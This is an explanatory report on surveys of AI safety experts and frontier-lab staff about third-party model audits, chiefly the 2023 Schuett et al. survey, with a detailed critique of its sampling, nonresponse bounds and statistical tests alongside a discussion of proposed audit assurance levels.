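# Surveys of AI researchers and lab staff on third-party model audits

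## What is a third-party model audit, and whose views on it have been surveyed?

A third-party model audit is an assessment of an AI model's safety by a body outside the company that built it. Independent audits have a long history in fields such as accounting, where an outside firm checks a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. In AI, they mostly concern the frontier labs, the few companies (such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies already test their models before release, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

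Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and people close to the labs, and the results appear in debates about whether labs should accept outside checks. The respondents differed greatly from survey to survey, and the largest survey had no questions about audits.

### Audits and the things that resemble them

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists how far they agreed with the statement "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Nearly all agreed. By "AGI lab" they meant a company with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also counted Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. The statement doesn't specify who the auditor is, what the auditor gets to see,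 or what happens if the model does badly. The researchers deliberately kept their statements general, and they suspect that this raised agreement.

A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) gave its respondents a more detailed description. It described an outside assessment before deployment that yields a judgement on the model's safety, or an input to such a judgement. The auditor could be a government or an independent body, and would get access to a fine-tuning API (an interface through which an outsider can train the model further and see what it then does) or other suitable technical means. Because an input is enough, a bare set of test results would count as an audit if somebody else used them to reach a verdict, which leaves little difference between an audit and an ordinary outside evaluation.

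Suppose a lab called Larch plans to release a model, Larch 3, and has a written policy against releasing any model that can break into a well-defended company network on its own.

In April, Larch hires a testing firm, which runs the model through 40 hacking exercises and reports that it completed nine. This is an external pre-deployment evaluation. The firm is not asked to judge whether nine is too many. In the same month, a dozen outside specialists spend two weeks trying to make the model misbehave, and discover that it will help with an attack if they split the request into innocent-looking pieces. This is external red teaming, which is good at finding failures but can't show that there are none.

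The audit tests Larch's claim that the model falls below the threshold set in Larch's policy. The auditor reads the test results and the red team's notes, runs further tests on a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, and judges whether the claim holds. The audit thus uses the evaluation and the red teaming as evidence, and adds a conclusion that outsiders can compare with a standard.

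An outside auditor could conduct a governance audit of Larch without using the model. The auditor would examine who had the power to stop the release, whether the head of safety objected, and whether any objection reached the board.

An audit is internal if it serves the company's own risk management and reports directly to the board. Despite the name, Larch's own employees don't have to do it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company may outsource some or all of the work. An internal audit of Larch could cover the model, the systems around it (such as who can copy the model's files) or the company's decision-making, and the public might never see the result.

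Schuett and colleagues asked about external red teams, governance audits and internal audit teams in separate statements, so agreement with one does not show agreement with another. Uuk and colleagues also listed "external assessment of testing procedure" as a separate measure. At Larch, this would mean bringing in a firm to check how well the lab ran its own dangerous-capability tests.

Much of the work outsiders now do for the labs is model evaluation. Gomez and colleagues give three examples: METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which tests for skill at cyberattacks. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that outside assurance yet covers a lab's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework.

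### How much the word "audit" can cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed current definition. It uses *evaluation* to mean measuring or characterizing a system or the organization running it, *verification* to mean checking whether a specific claim is true, and *assessment* to mean any activity that involves either. In a frontier AI audit, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit must also be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a great deal of outside testing does not qualify because it relies on the public product.

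Their definition also makes the company, rather than the model, the object of the audit. This is meant to avoid what they call an abstraction error, where an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the risk. For example, Larch 3 might pass every test while Larch's own research team uses a more capable version with no filters, or Larch might change the filters a week after the auditor leaves. An audit of one model before one release, which is what the 2023 statement describes, can miss both problems.

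Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

An AAL-1 audit covers one system and lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model through an API, switch some safeguards on and off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious mismatches between the company's policies and its paperwork. They cannot find anything the company sets out to hide, because they largely accept its statements without checking them. Even by the paper's own account, some standards in other industries would not call this an audit. Its estimated cost in the paper is roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and early pilots have already taken place.

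AAL-2 takes at least months and covers company practice as well as one or more systems. The auditors get a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. They rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether it reported the results honestly, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors could still miss a secret training run. The estimated cost is $1 million or more. In January 2026 the authors expected this level to become achievable by early to mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting the labs' intellectual property.

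At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. Monitoring is continuous, and someone other than the company must pay the auditors. An audit at this level should catch most concealment, but it might miss a very sophisticated deception that compromised the monitoring itself.

AAL-4 is designed for a company that will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and the computing hardware supplies cryptographic evidence of what has run on it. Brundage and colleagues call the result "treaty-grade" and suggest it could be used to check a safety agreement between the United States and China. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.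 Either could cost several million dollars a year, though they attach "very high uncertainty" to all these cost figures. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

This scale was proposed by people who want audits to happen, including some who work at METR and Apollo Research, which already do this kind of testing. It is still useful for interpreting survey answers. Somebody who agreed in 2023 that labs should commission model audits before deployment might have pictured three weeks of API access or several months of access to logs and staff, since the statement fits both. The statement probably does not cover AAL-3 or AAL-4, which describe permanent oversight of a whole company, and it would be a mistake to count the 2023 respondents as supporters of those levels.

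### Four groups of people

Claims that "AI researchers" or "the labs" favor audits tend to run together four populations.

Conference authors in machine learning are by far the largest group that anyone has surveyed. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among people who publish at top AI venues since 2016. The 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew 2,778 researchers. These researchers know how to build AI systems but may not have thought about how to audit one. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts describes the survey as covering when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be. The survey is a source on concern about AI, and Fortune (2026) cites the 2022 wave as one.

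AI safety and governance specialists, a much smaller group, are the ones who answered the questions about audits. Schuett and colleagues selected people for their knowledge of how labs should manage risk. Uuk and colleagues also included specialists in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Lab staff include everyone a frontier lab employs, whether they train models or sell them. Of the 51 respondents in 2023, 25 worked at labs, but the researchers had picked them as experts on safety and governance, so their answers are weak evidence of what colleagues in other jobs think. A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, comes closer to covering all staff. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and opened it to any employee of six labs: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI,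 Anthropic and Meta. Its listed topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure, but not audits.

Staff opinion might matter because labs compete for a small number of researchers who could work elsewhere. A lab that ignores a view most of them hold may find it harder to hire and keep them. Lab employees sometimes act together, and Fortune reports a July 2026 letter involving more than 1,300 of them across the frontier labs. Whether such pressure could make a lab accept an audit is a separate question.

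None of these surveys questioned the fourth population, the companies themselves. A company's position shows in what it announces, signs and pays for. The gap between companies and their employees was visible in 2023. People from Google DeepMind and Anthropic responded to the survey by Schuett and colleagues, who could find no statement from either company that it planned to commission third-party model audits, though OpenAI had announced such a plan. Schuett and colleagues also note that respondents did not represent their employers.

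### The surveys side by side

Mean agreement is the average answer on a five-point scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), excluding "I don't know" answers. A purposive sample is a group that researchers choose for its expertise rather than at random, so its percentages do not estimate the views of any wider population. The response rate is the share of invited people who answered.

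| Survey | Year | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Asked about audits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, ESPAI | 2016 | Conference authors | 352 | Not in AI Impacts' list | No |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI | 2022 | Conference authors | 738 | Not in AI Impacts' list | No |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI | 2023 | Conference authors | 2,778 | Not in AI Impacts' list | No |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI | 2024 | Conference authors | 1,580 | Not in AI Impacts' list | No |
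| Schuett and colleagues | 2023 | Safety and governance specialists, about half of them at labs | 51 of 92 invited | 55.4% | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | Specialists in AI safety and four areas of risk | 76 of 303 invited | 25% | Yes |
| AIWI | Undated | Staff of six labs | None reported | None reported | Not among listed topics |

The two surveys that included questions about audits used purposive samples and received 127 responses in total, though some people may have answered both. The large numbers in the table all come from the survey that had no questions about audits.

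People who don't answer a survey sometimes differ from those who do. People in industry made up 17.2% of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues invited, but 7.9% of those who answered. About six of some 52 people in industry replied, or roughly one in nine, compared with one in four for the survey overall. The researchers suggest that the academics and nonprofit staff, who were overrepresented as a result, may worry more about AI risk than people in industry do.

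## What did the 2023 expert survey find about third-party audits?

The claim that 98% of experts want labs to commission third-party audits comes from the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. The figure is accurate, but it describes 51 hand-picked people who probably spent about 15 seconds on a single general statement. Most of the other 49 statements in the survey received nearly as much support.

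### How the survey worked

Schuett and his six co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an organization that studies how companies and governments should handle advanced AI. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people they invited answered.

To choose whom to survey, the researchers first listed sectors: labs, academia, civil society, and a remaining group that included government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then chose organizations within each sector and people within each organization, and added some experts from outside those organizations. They judged expertise by a person's publications and role, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part. They acknowledge that the list probably leaned toward experts they already knew. Of the 51 respondents, 33 agreed to be named, including the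 computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, Jason Matheny of RAND and Robert Trager of GovAI itself.

Respondents read definitions of the main terms and then rated 50 statements about what labs should do, some of which described things labs already did or planned. Everyone had to answer 30 statements and could skip the other 20.

The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes. Respondents rated about 45 statements each on average, which leaves roughly 15 seconds per statement at most. In that time they could judge whether an idea sounded right, but could hardly think through how a lab would carry it out.

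On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, the researchers invited the same 92 people to a one-hour online workshop on how labs could put such practices in place. Twenty-one came, and the hosts reminded them to fill in the survey. Some may have answered just after discussing the topic with the researchers and each other. The published results don't separate their answers from the rest, so it's hard to know whether the workshop affected the results.

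### How audits scored

The statement on red teaming was almost identical to the one on audits: "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models." Both were among the 30 statements that all respondents had to answer.

On audits, 43 people strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. Nobody chose the middle option or "I don't know". On the scale from -2 to 2, the mean agreement was therefore:

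(43 × 2 + 7 × 1 + 1 × (-1)) / 51 = 92 / 51 = 1.80

The 98% is simply 50 out of 51.

Red teaming also had the support of 50 of the 51 respondents, with a mean of 1.76. Its answers total 90 points, compared with 92 for audits. Two people each changing one answer by one step on the scale would have closed that gap, so there is no reason to think the respondents preferred audits to red teaming.

These scores look less remarkable next to the rest of the survey. Schuett and colleagues report that, on average, 85.2% of the people who rated a statement agreed with it, and only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Six other statements matched the 98% for audits. The only one of the 50 statements without majority support was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, which 42% agreed with. A statement about audits with only average support would therefore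 have scored about 85%.

Some respondents may have tended to agree with whatever was proposed, which would have produced high scores throughout because nearly every statement recommended a precaution. But respondents did rate some statements much higher than others. The mean for all 50 statements was 1.39, and individual means ranged from 0.44 to 1.90. Third-party audits tied for third with safety restrictions on deployed models, behind pre-deployment risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities.

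The share who agreed *strongly* is more informative than the 98%, because it varied much more across the survey. It was 84% for model audits, again the third highest in the survey, and 46% for audits of lab governance. Model audits therefore stood out, but less than the 98% alone would lead a reader to think.

### Other kinds of outside scrutiny

Seven of the statements are about letting outsiders examine a lab or its models. This table shows the counts Schuett and colleagues report for them. "Agreed" includes both levels of agreement.

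| What labs should do | Required? | Answered | Strongly agreed | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits before deployment | Yes | 51 | 43 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Commission external red teams before deployment | Yes | 51 | 42 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Increase external scrutiny in proportion to capabilities | Yes | 51 | 32 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
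| Publish the results of external scrutiny | No | 38 | 19 | 34 | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Commission third-party governance audits | No | 37 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | Yes | 51 | 21 | 43 | 3 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinize models before deployment | No | 39 | 7 | 23 | 6 | 7 | 0.72 |

Three of these statements were optional, and 12 to 14 people skipped each one. If the people who skipped a statement supported it unusually strongly or weakly, its mean is misleading.

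Skipped answers can't explain why model audits scored higher. If all 14 people who skipped the statement on governance audits had strongly agreed with it, its mean would have risen from 1.34 to 1.53, still well below the 1.80 for model audits. Under the same assumption, the means would be 1.57 for publication of results and 1.07 for scrutiny by other labs.

It could explain some of the order lower in the ranking. If the same 14 people would have strongly disagreed, the mean for governance audits would fall to 0.39, below the current score for scrutiny by other labs. That is unlikely, but because it is possible, a claim such as "experts prefer publishing results to governance audits" has little support.

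A lab's degree of control may explain part of the decline in support. A lab chooses the auditor and the red team it hires, whereas independent researchers and competitors have their own purposes. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table but not governance audits, which the lab would also commission.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that governance audits may have scored lower because fewer people know about them. I'm not sure the survey answers support this.

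Only two of the 37 people who rated the statement about governance audits chose "I don't know", compared with 13 of 51 for enterprise risk management (a company-wide system for tracking risks), which the researchers admit they should have explained better. But some respondents with only a vague idea of governance audits might still have chosen "somewhat agree".

The low score for scrutiny by other labs may reflect concern about competition more than opposition to scrutiny, because a lab that opens an unreleased model to a rival's researchers risks giving away trade secrets. Seven of the 39 people who answered said they didn't know, so agreement was 59% among all 39 but 72% among the 32 who expressed a view.

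Two statements outside the table are relevant to who should do the audits. Respondents gave 1.06 to registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" and 0.90 to notifying one before deployment. On registration, the researchers speculate that respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate. Respondents supported hiring an auditor more strongly than telling a government about the model, so it would be risky to read the 98% as support for government auditors.

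All of these explanations are guesses, because the researchers didn't ask respondents for their reasons. The statements also differ in who does the examining, what they examine, and whether it happens before or after release. A survey designed to explain the decline would change one of these at a time.

### What the statement left open

The audit statement does not specify who the auditor is, what follows from a bad result, what an audit would cost, or when labs should start. Schuett and colleagues note that some respondents may have taken "should" to mean now, and others to mean once labs get close to AGI.

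Larch, the imaginary lab described earlier, wants to release Larch 3, but its auditor asks for four more months and a competitor plans to release a similar model in two. One person who strongly agreed with the statement might think Larch should wait, while another might think it should buy a quicker, shallower audit. If the auditor concludes that the model is too dangerous, Larch could release it anyway and still have done what the statement recommends, because it commissioned an audit before deployment.

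The researchers called the high agreement with their general statements "a feature, not a bug". They reasoned that best practices develop in stages, and that knowing early which ideas have broad support helps people work out the details and turn those ideas into standards or law. A survey that specified every detail might have recorded disagreements about the details and missed the agreement on the general ideas.

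In *New Survey*, GovAI's own summary from June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues described "overwhelming" expert support for audits and four other practices. That is a fair description of support for the idea of audits, but it would be misleading to apply it to any particular audit regime, because respondents were never shown one.

Two later reviewers raised the same problem. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) summarizes two evaluations commissioned by The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research. Both evaluators rated the survey paper highly and thought it valuable for policy, though the second evaluation had what the organizers call a minor conflict of interest. The post *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* quotes a reviewer who asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they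 significantly delayed product releases". The reviewer thought the statements mostly captured agreement in principle, and worried that the sample contained too many people who already favored strict safety norms.

The responses on pausing development partly answer the worry about costs. Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", with a mean of 1.61. These respondents therefore endorsed at least one practice that is clearly expensive. But people can agree with this statement while disagreeing completely about what counts as "sufficiently dangerous".

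More detail might have raised agreement with some statements. The researchers suspect that some statements about how to release models scored lower because they were too general, since the right approach depends on the model. Asking about a concrete audit might reveal opposition, or it might reassure people who feared something worse, but we can't tell which from the survey.

### The people who did not answer

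Forty-one of the 92 people invited did not respond. What could their silence have hidden?

The share of all 92 people who agreed with the audit statement must lie between 54% and 99%, assuming that those who answered meant what they said. The lower figure (50 of 92) is the result if all 41 people who did not answer disagreed, and the higher figure (91 of 92) is the result if they all agreed.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) give the general version of this calculation for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who agree. If we know nothing about what nonrespondents think, the share of the whole group who agree can be anywhere from *p* × *r* to *p* × *r* + (1 - *r*). This range is 1 - *r* wide, which is the share of people who didn't respond. For the audit statement, *r* is 0.554 and *p* is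 0.980, which gives a range of 54% to 99%.

The 54% is a lower bound that assumes all 41 people who didn't respond opposed audits. Nothing suggests that they did, since only one of the 51 respondents was opposed. Some may have been busy, and others may never have seen the invitation. The researchers sent extra emails in the last three days partly because they feared that spam filters had caught the earlier ones. If the missing people had agreed at the survey's average rate of 85.2%, total agreement would be about 92%.

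Statisticians disagree about how useful such bounds are. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that William Cochran tried them for surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very conservative. Dominitz and Manski illustrate the problem with a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, the bounds on a candidate's support cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

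In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defends reporting bounds. A precise estimate often depends on assumptions that nobody can support, and comparing it with a bound shows readers how much of its precision came from those assumptions. People who disagree about the assumptions can still accept the bound.

The lower bound is above half, so a majority of the 92 invited experts supported the audit statement even if everyone who didn't answer disagreed. The same method doesn't guarantee a majority for *strong* agreement, where the lower bound is 43 of 92 (47%), or for governance audits, where it is 32 of 92 (35%).

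The bound covers only the 92 people invited, and Schuett and colleagues think they probably missed some experts. They argue that the list still includes a large share of the leading people in a small field. They also recommend that future surveys include more junior people and specialists from other fields, such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. A safety engineer from aviation, who has seen what outside inspections cost and which problems they find, might have answered quite differently from someone who has only read about AI audits.

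The confidence intervals that the researchers plot around each mean need to be interpreted with caution. The standard error for model audits is 0.07, which gives an interval of roughly 1.66 to 1.95. This interval reflects the uncertainty from random sampling, but the researchers chose whom to invite deliberately, and almost half of those invited did not reply.

### Obstacles named at the workshop

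The workshop on 5 May addressed the practical difficulties more directly than the survey did. It followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was discussed but not who said it. The researchers asked what stood in the way of best practices for labs, and one participant suggested separating the obstacles to identifying best practices from the obstacles to getting labs to adopt them.

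Participants mentioned a lack of suitable criteria for evaluations, such as model audits, as one difficulty in working out the practices. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants audits soon. An auditor of Larch 3 in 2023 would have had few agreed standards to check it against, unlike an accountant, who can check a company's books against accounting standards. Participants also pointed to disputed definitions, including that of AGI, disagreement about how soon AGI might arrive, and the speed of the field, which leaves little time to try a practice and improve it.

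Survey participants described a collective action problem in adopting audits, in which a lab might accept lower profits for more safety only if its competitors do the same. For example, if only one lab waits four months for an auditor, it loses sales that its competitors do not. A lab may also tell itself that if it doesn't get there first, a less responsible company will. Competitors could try to solve this by agreeing to wait together, but participants warned that cooperation between labs raises antitrust concerns.

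Liability was another obstacle. If an audit identifies a risk and the lab discloses it, someone could use that information against the lab in a lawsuit. A lab's lawyers might therefore advise against commissioning an audit, even if its researchers would welcome one.

Participants then listed questions that needed research. Two were directly about audits: how outsiders can scrutinize a model without exposing sensitive information, and what a robust auditing system would look like, including what the AI industry could learn from others. Survey respondents raised similar points when asked which practices were missing from the survey's list. One proposed that labs coordinate on best practices for external auditing and red teaming, and another wanted auditing methods that preserve privacy.

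In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that there was still no way to confidently verify companies' safety and security claims.

Some workshop participants suggested enforcing the established practices through a third party, which would check that labs follow them and would be freer than lab staff to voice concerns in public. Others thought labs would need outside pressure, through binding regulation or greater public awareness.

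## Did lab staff answer differently from outside experts?

Lab staff and outside experts gave nearly the same answers about third-party model audits in the 2023 survey. Mean agreement was 1.80 among the 25 respondents who worked at labs, and 1.82 among both academics and people from civil society (think tanks and nonprofits).

Only one set of answers fits the published means, standard errors and totals. Of the 25 lab respondents, 22 strongly agreed, two somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. Of the 22 respondents from academia and civil society, 18 strongly agreed and four somewhat agreed. Lab staff were slightly more likely to agree strongly (88% against 82%), but the only person in the survey who disagreed also worked at a lab. Without that answer, the lab mean would have been 1.92.

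A gap of 0.3 in either direction could easily have come from chance, even if the samples had been random. And because nearly everyone chose the top of the scale, the survey couldn't have shown whether one group wanted audits much more than another.

This table gives the mean agreement that Schuett and colleagues report for each group, on audits and on some related practices.

| What labs should do | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society |
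|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits before deployment | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Commission external red teams before deployment | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Increase external scrutiny in proportion to capabilities | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Publish the results of external scrutiny | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
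| Pause development if a model is sufficiently dangerous | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Commission third-party governance audits | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.20 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinize models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

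### Did lab staff agree more overall?

Schuett and colleagues report that, on average, lab staff agreed more strongly with the 50 statements than the other groups did. The mean was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, and they describe the lab staff's lead over each group as statistically significant. They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. The result has serious problems, which limit its use as evidence that the labs' own employees want stricter practices.

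The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other. U is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three lab employees have average scores of 1.7, 1.5 and 1.2, and two academics have 1.6 and 1.0. The lab employee scores higher in four of the six pairs, so U is 4. If the groups were alike, we would expect U to be around 3, half the number of pairs. The test calculates how often chance alone would put U at least this far from 3.

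The Mann-Whitney U statistic can't be larger than the number of pairs made by matching each respondent in one group with each respondent in the other. With 25 lab respondents and 13 academics, the maximum is 325, but the paper reports a U of 325,295. The researchers most likely entered every rating as a separate observation, so someone who rated 45 statements counted as 45 people.

The test assumes that ratings are independent, but one person's ratings usually are not, because some people tend to agree with most proposals and others are more critical. Suppose only a tenth of the variation in ratings came from these differences between people, and the rest was independent. Forty-five ratings from one person would then give roughly as much information about the group's average as eight ratings from eight different people. A test that counts them as 45 independent ratings makes the evidence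 look much stronger than it is. Two or three unusually critical academics could produce a statistically significant difference between academia and the labs.

The researchers used a stricter significance threshold (0.017 instead of 0.05) because they were comparing three pairs of groups, but this doesn't correct for repeated ratings from the same person. A better test would average each person's ratings and compare the 25 lab averages with the 13 academic ones. Outsiders can't run this test because the researchers withheld the demographic data to protect respondents' anonymity.

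The comparison with civil society is even harder to explain. The paper reports a U of 1,106,715, but U can't exceed the number of pairs being compared. If all 25 lab respondents and all 13 people from civil society had rated all 50 statements, there would have been 1,250 and 650 ratings, or 812,500 pairs. Treating each rating as a separate person therefore doesn't fully explain the reported figure, and there must be some other error or an unreported difference in the data.

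The overall means don't match the paper's own tables either. One table lists each statement's mean and number of respondents, for lab staff and for academia and civil society combined. Weighting each mean by its number of respondents gives an overall mean of 1.44 for both groups (about 1,610 points from 1,119 ratings for lab staff, and about 1,290 points from 895 ratings for the others). The reported mean of 1.16 for academics is especially puzzling, because their mean was below 1.16 on fewer than ten of the 50 statements.

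The reported group sizes are also inconsistent. The text lists 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, but the table of means by sector lists 11 of each. Respondents could choose more than one sector, and the 51 of them made 57 choices, so the smaller numbers may come from assigning each person to a single group. With 11 academics, the largest possible U would be only 275.

The survey's published tables show no overall gap between lab staff and outsiders in their support for safety practices. This doesn't prove that the two groups supported them equally, but the survey is not evidence that lab staff favor them more.

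### Where the groups seemed to differ

Lab staff and academics appear to differ widely on some individual statements. Lab staff were less supportive than academics of pausing development, notifying a state actor, registering training runs and having an internal audit team. They were more supportive of letting in researchers from other labs, and somewhat more supportive of giving independent researchers access to deployed models.

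Schuett and colleagues tested each statement separately and found no significant difference between sectors on any of them. They warn that tests on such small groups can be "capricious" and may miss real differences. For example, only 18 lab respondents and 12 others gave a usable answer on scrutiny by other labs.

Of the 50 gaps between lab staff and respondents from academia and civil society combined, three are more than twice their standard error: those on pausing, notifying a state actor, and scrutiny by other labs. Chance alone would produce about two or three gaps that large even if the groups held identical views on everything. Some of these differences may still be real, but we can't tell which.

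The gap on pausing is the most relevant to audits, because an audit has little effect if a bad result never stops anything. The only two people who disagreed with pausing worked at labs. All 22 respondents from academia and civil society agreed, 20 of them strongly. But at least 21 of the 25 lab respondents also agreed, so the groups differed mostly in how strongly they agreed.

If the gap is real, self-interest is one possible reason, since a pause would cost lab staff and their employers money. But lab staff may have thought harder about what a pause involves, because people who have tested models for dangerous capabilities know how hard it is to say when a result is "sufficiently dangerous". They may also have shared the worry, raised at the workshop, about a lab acting alone. The survey can't separate these explanations.

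I don't think distrust of governments alone can explain why lab staff gave lower scores to telling governments about training runs and new models. Lab staff gave a mean score of 1.71 to reporting accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs, almost the same as academics (1.73) and slightly above civil society (1.64). They may have been comfortable telling a government what had gone wrong, but less comfortable giving it advance notice that could lead to a power to block a release.

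Lab staff may also have given lower scores because they were unsure about the details. Two people answered "I don't know" on registration and three on notification, and all five answers came from lab staff. The means exclude these answers, but other lab staff with similar doubts may have chosen "somewhat agree" or the middle option.

Lab staff were less supportive than academics of internal audit and enterprise risk management (0.71 against 1.38 for the latter), but more supportive of a board risk committee (1.61 against 1.00) and a chief risk officer (1.53 against 0.83). Any explanation based on a general dislike of bureaucracy has to account for the last two results, since those measures are just as bureaucratic. However, the statements about them were optional or attracted few usable answers, so they may not deserve much weight either.

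Lab staff were more supportive of scrutiny by other labs than outside experts were, which is surprising if their companies worry about trade secrets. Perhaps lab researchers trust fellow specialists more than outsiders do, or would like to examine their competitors' models themselves. Academics and people from civil society might have seen scrutiny by other labs as the industry checking its own work. If so, the two groups would disagree about who counts as a suitable outside auditor, which matters even when everybody supports audits in principle.

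### Who were the lab respondents?

The researchers invited experts on safety and governance, so the 25 lab respondents were not representative of lab staff in 2023. A typical training infrastructure engineer or salesperson was unlikely to be invited.

Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named in the paper, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one (Jason Clinton) listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The list doesn't include job titles, but the paper cites a post by two of the Google DeepMind respondents, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, about the strategy of the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend.

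These 12 people make up almost half of the lab group, if they all counted themselves as lab staff. The remaining 13 are probably among the 18 respondents who didn't want their names published, and some or all of them may have worked at OpenAI or another lab. But at least 11 of the 25 seem to have come from Google DeepMind. If its safety researchers had unusual views, or had recently discussed audits with each other, this would have affected the lab average considerably.

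*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists the possible over-representation of safety-minded respondents as a key limitation. This problem is particularly serious for the lab group. The researchers wanted to survey academics who study AI governance, and an academic respondent may be fairly typical of that population. But an alignment researcher at a lab is much less likely to be typical of lab staff, because most of them do other work.

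Lab staff's jobs could push their answers in either direction. Those who look for dangers in models have more reason than most to welcome a second opinion, and an outside audit might strengthen their position inside the company. But they might also think that outsiders would do the work badly or take up time they could spend on more useful tests. The high score for audits suggests that these worries didn't outweigh the idea's general appeal, at least in a survey, where respondents didn't have to arrange an audit.

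Loyalty to an employer could also have affected the answers. OpenAI had announced a plan to commission audits, so any of its employees who took part were rating something their company had already endorsed. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where some of the named respondents worked, had made no known promise of that kind. The researchers also collected names on a separate form from the opinion survey.

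The survey provides evidence that safety and governance experts inside labs also supported third-party audits. Twenty-four of the 25 agreed that labs should commission them before deploying powerful models. This would have been worth knowing in 2023, because one could reasonably have expected people with access to the labs' own test results to see outside audits as unnecessary.

This does not show that 96% of lab staff support third-party audits. Suppose the imaginary lab Larch employs 2,000 people, and a survey asks only the 60 who work on safety and governance. If 57 of them want an outside audit of Larch 3, support across the company could still be anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%. The other 1,940 include the people who would have to delay the launch, give the auditor access to the model, and explain the wait to customers.

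## Do experts expect third-party audits to reduce risk?

In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether third-party audits would reduce four serious risks from AI. Between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the risk. But the researchers had told them to assume that the audits were required by law, done well and overseen by a competent regulator.

The 98% agreement in the 2023 survey was that labs *should* commission audits. People can agree with that for reasons other than believing that audits catch dangers. They might think that an audit is cheap compared with training a model, that the public deserves an independent account, or that auditors need practice to get good. People can also expect audits to work and still oppose them because they think the delay is worse than the danger. Uuk and colleagues also point out that experts who agree a measure could reduce a risk don't necessarily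 want it adopted.

### What the experts rated

Uuk and colleagues wanted to inform the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The Act addresses "systemic" risks, or large-scale harms that the most capable general-purpose models could cause across society. The researchers took four of these from the Act: CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), disruption of critical sectors, discrimination and other harmful bias, and damage to democratic processes.

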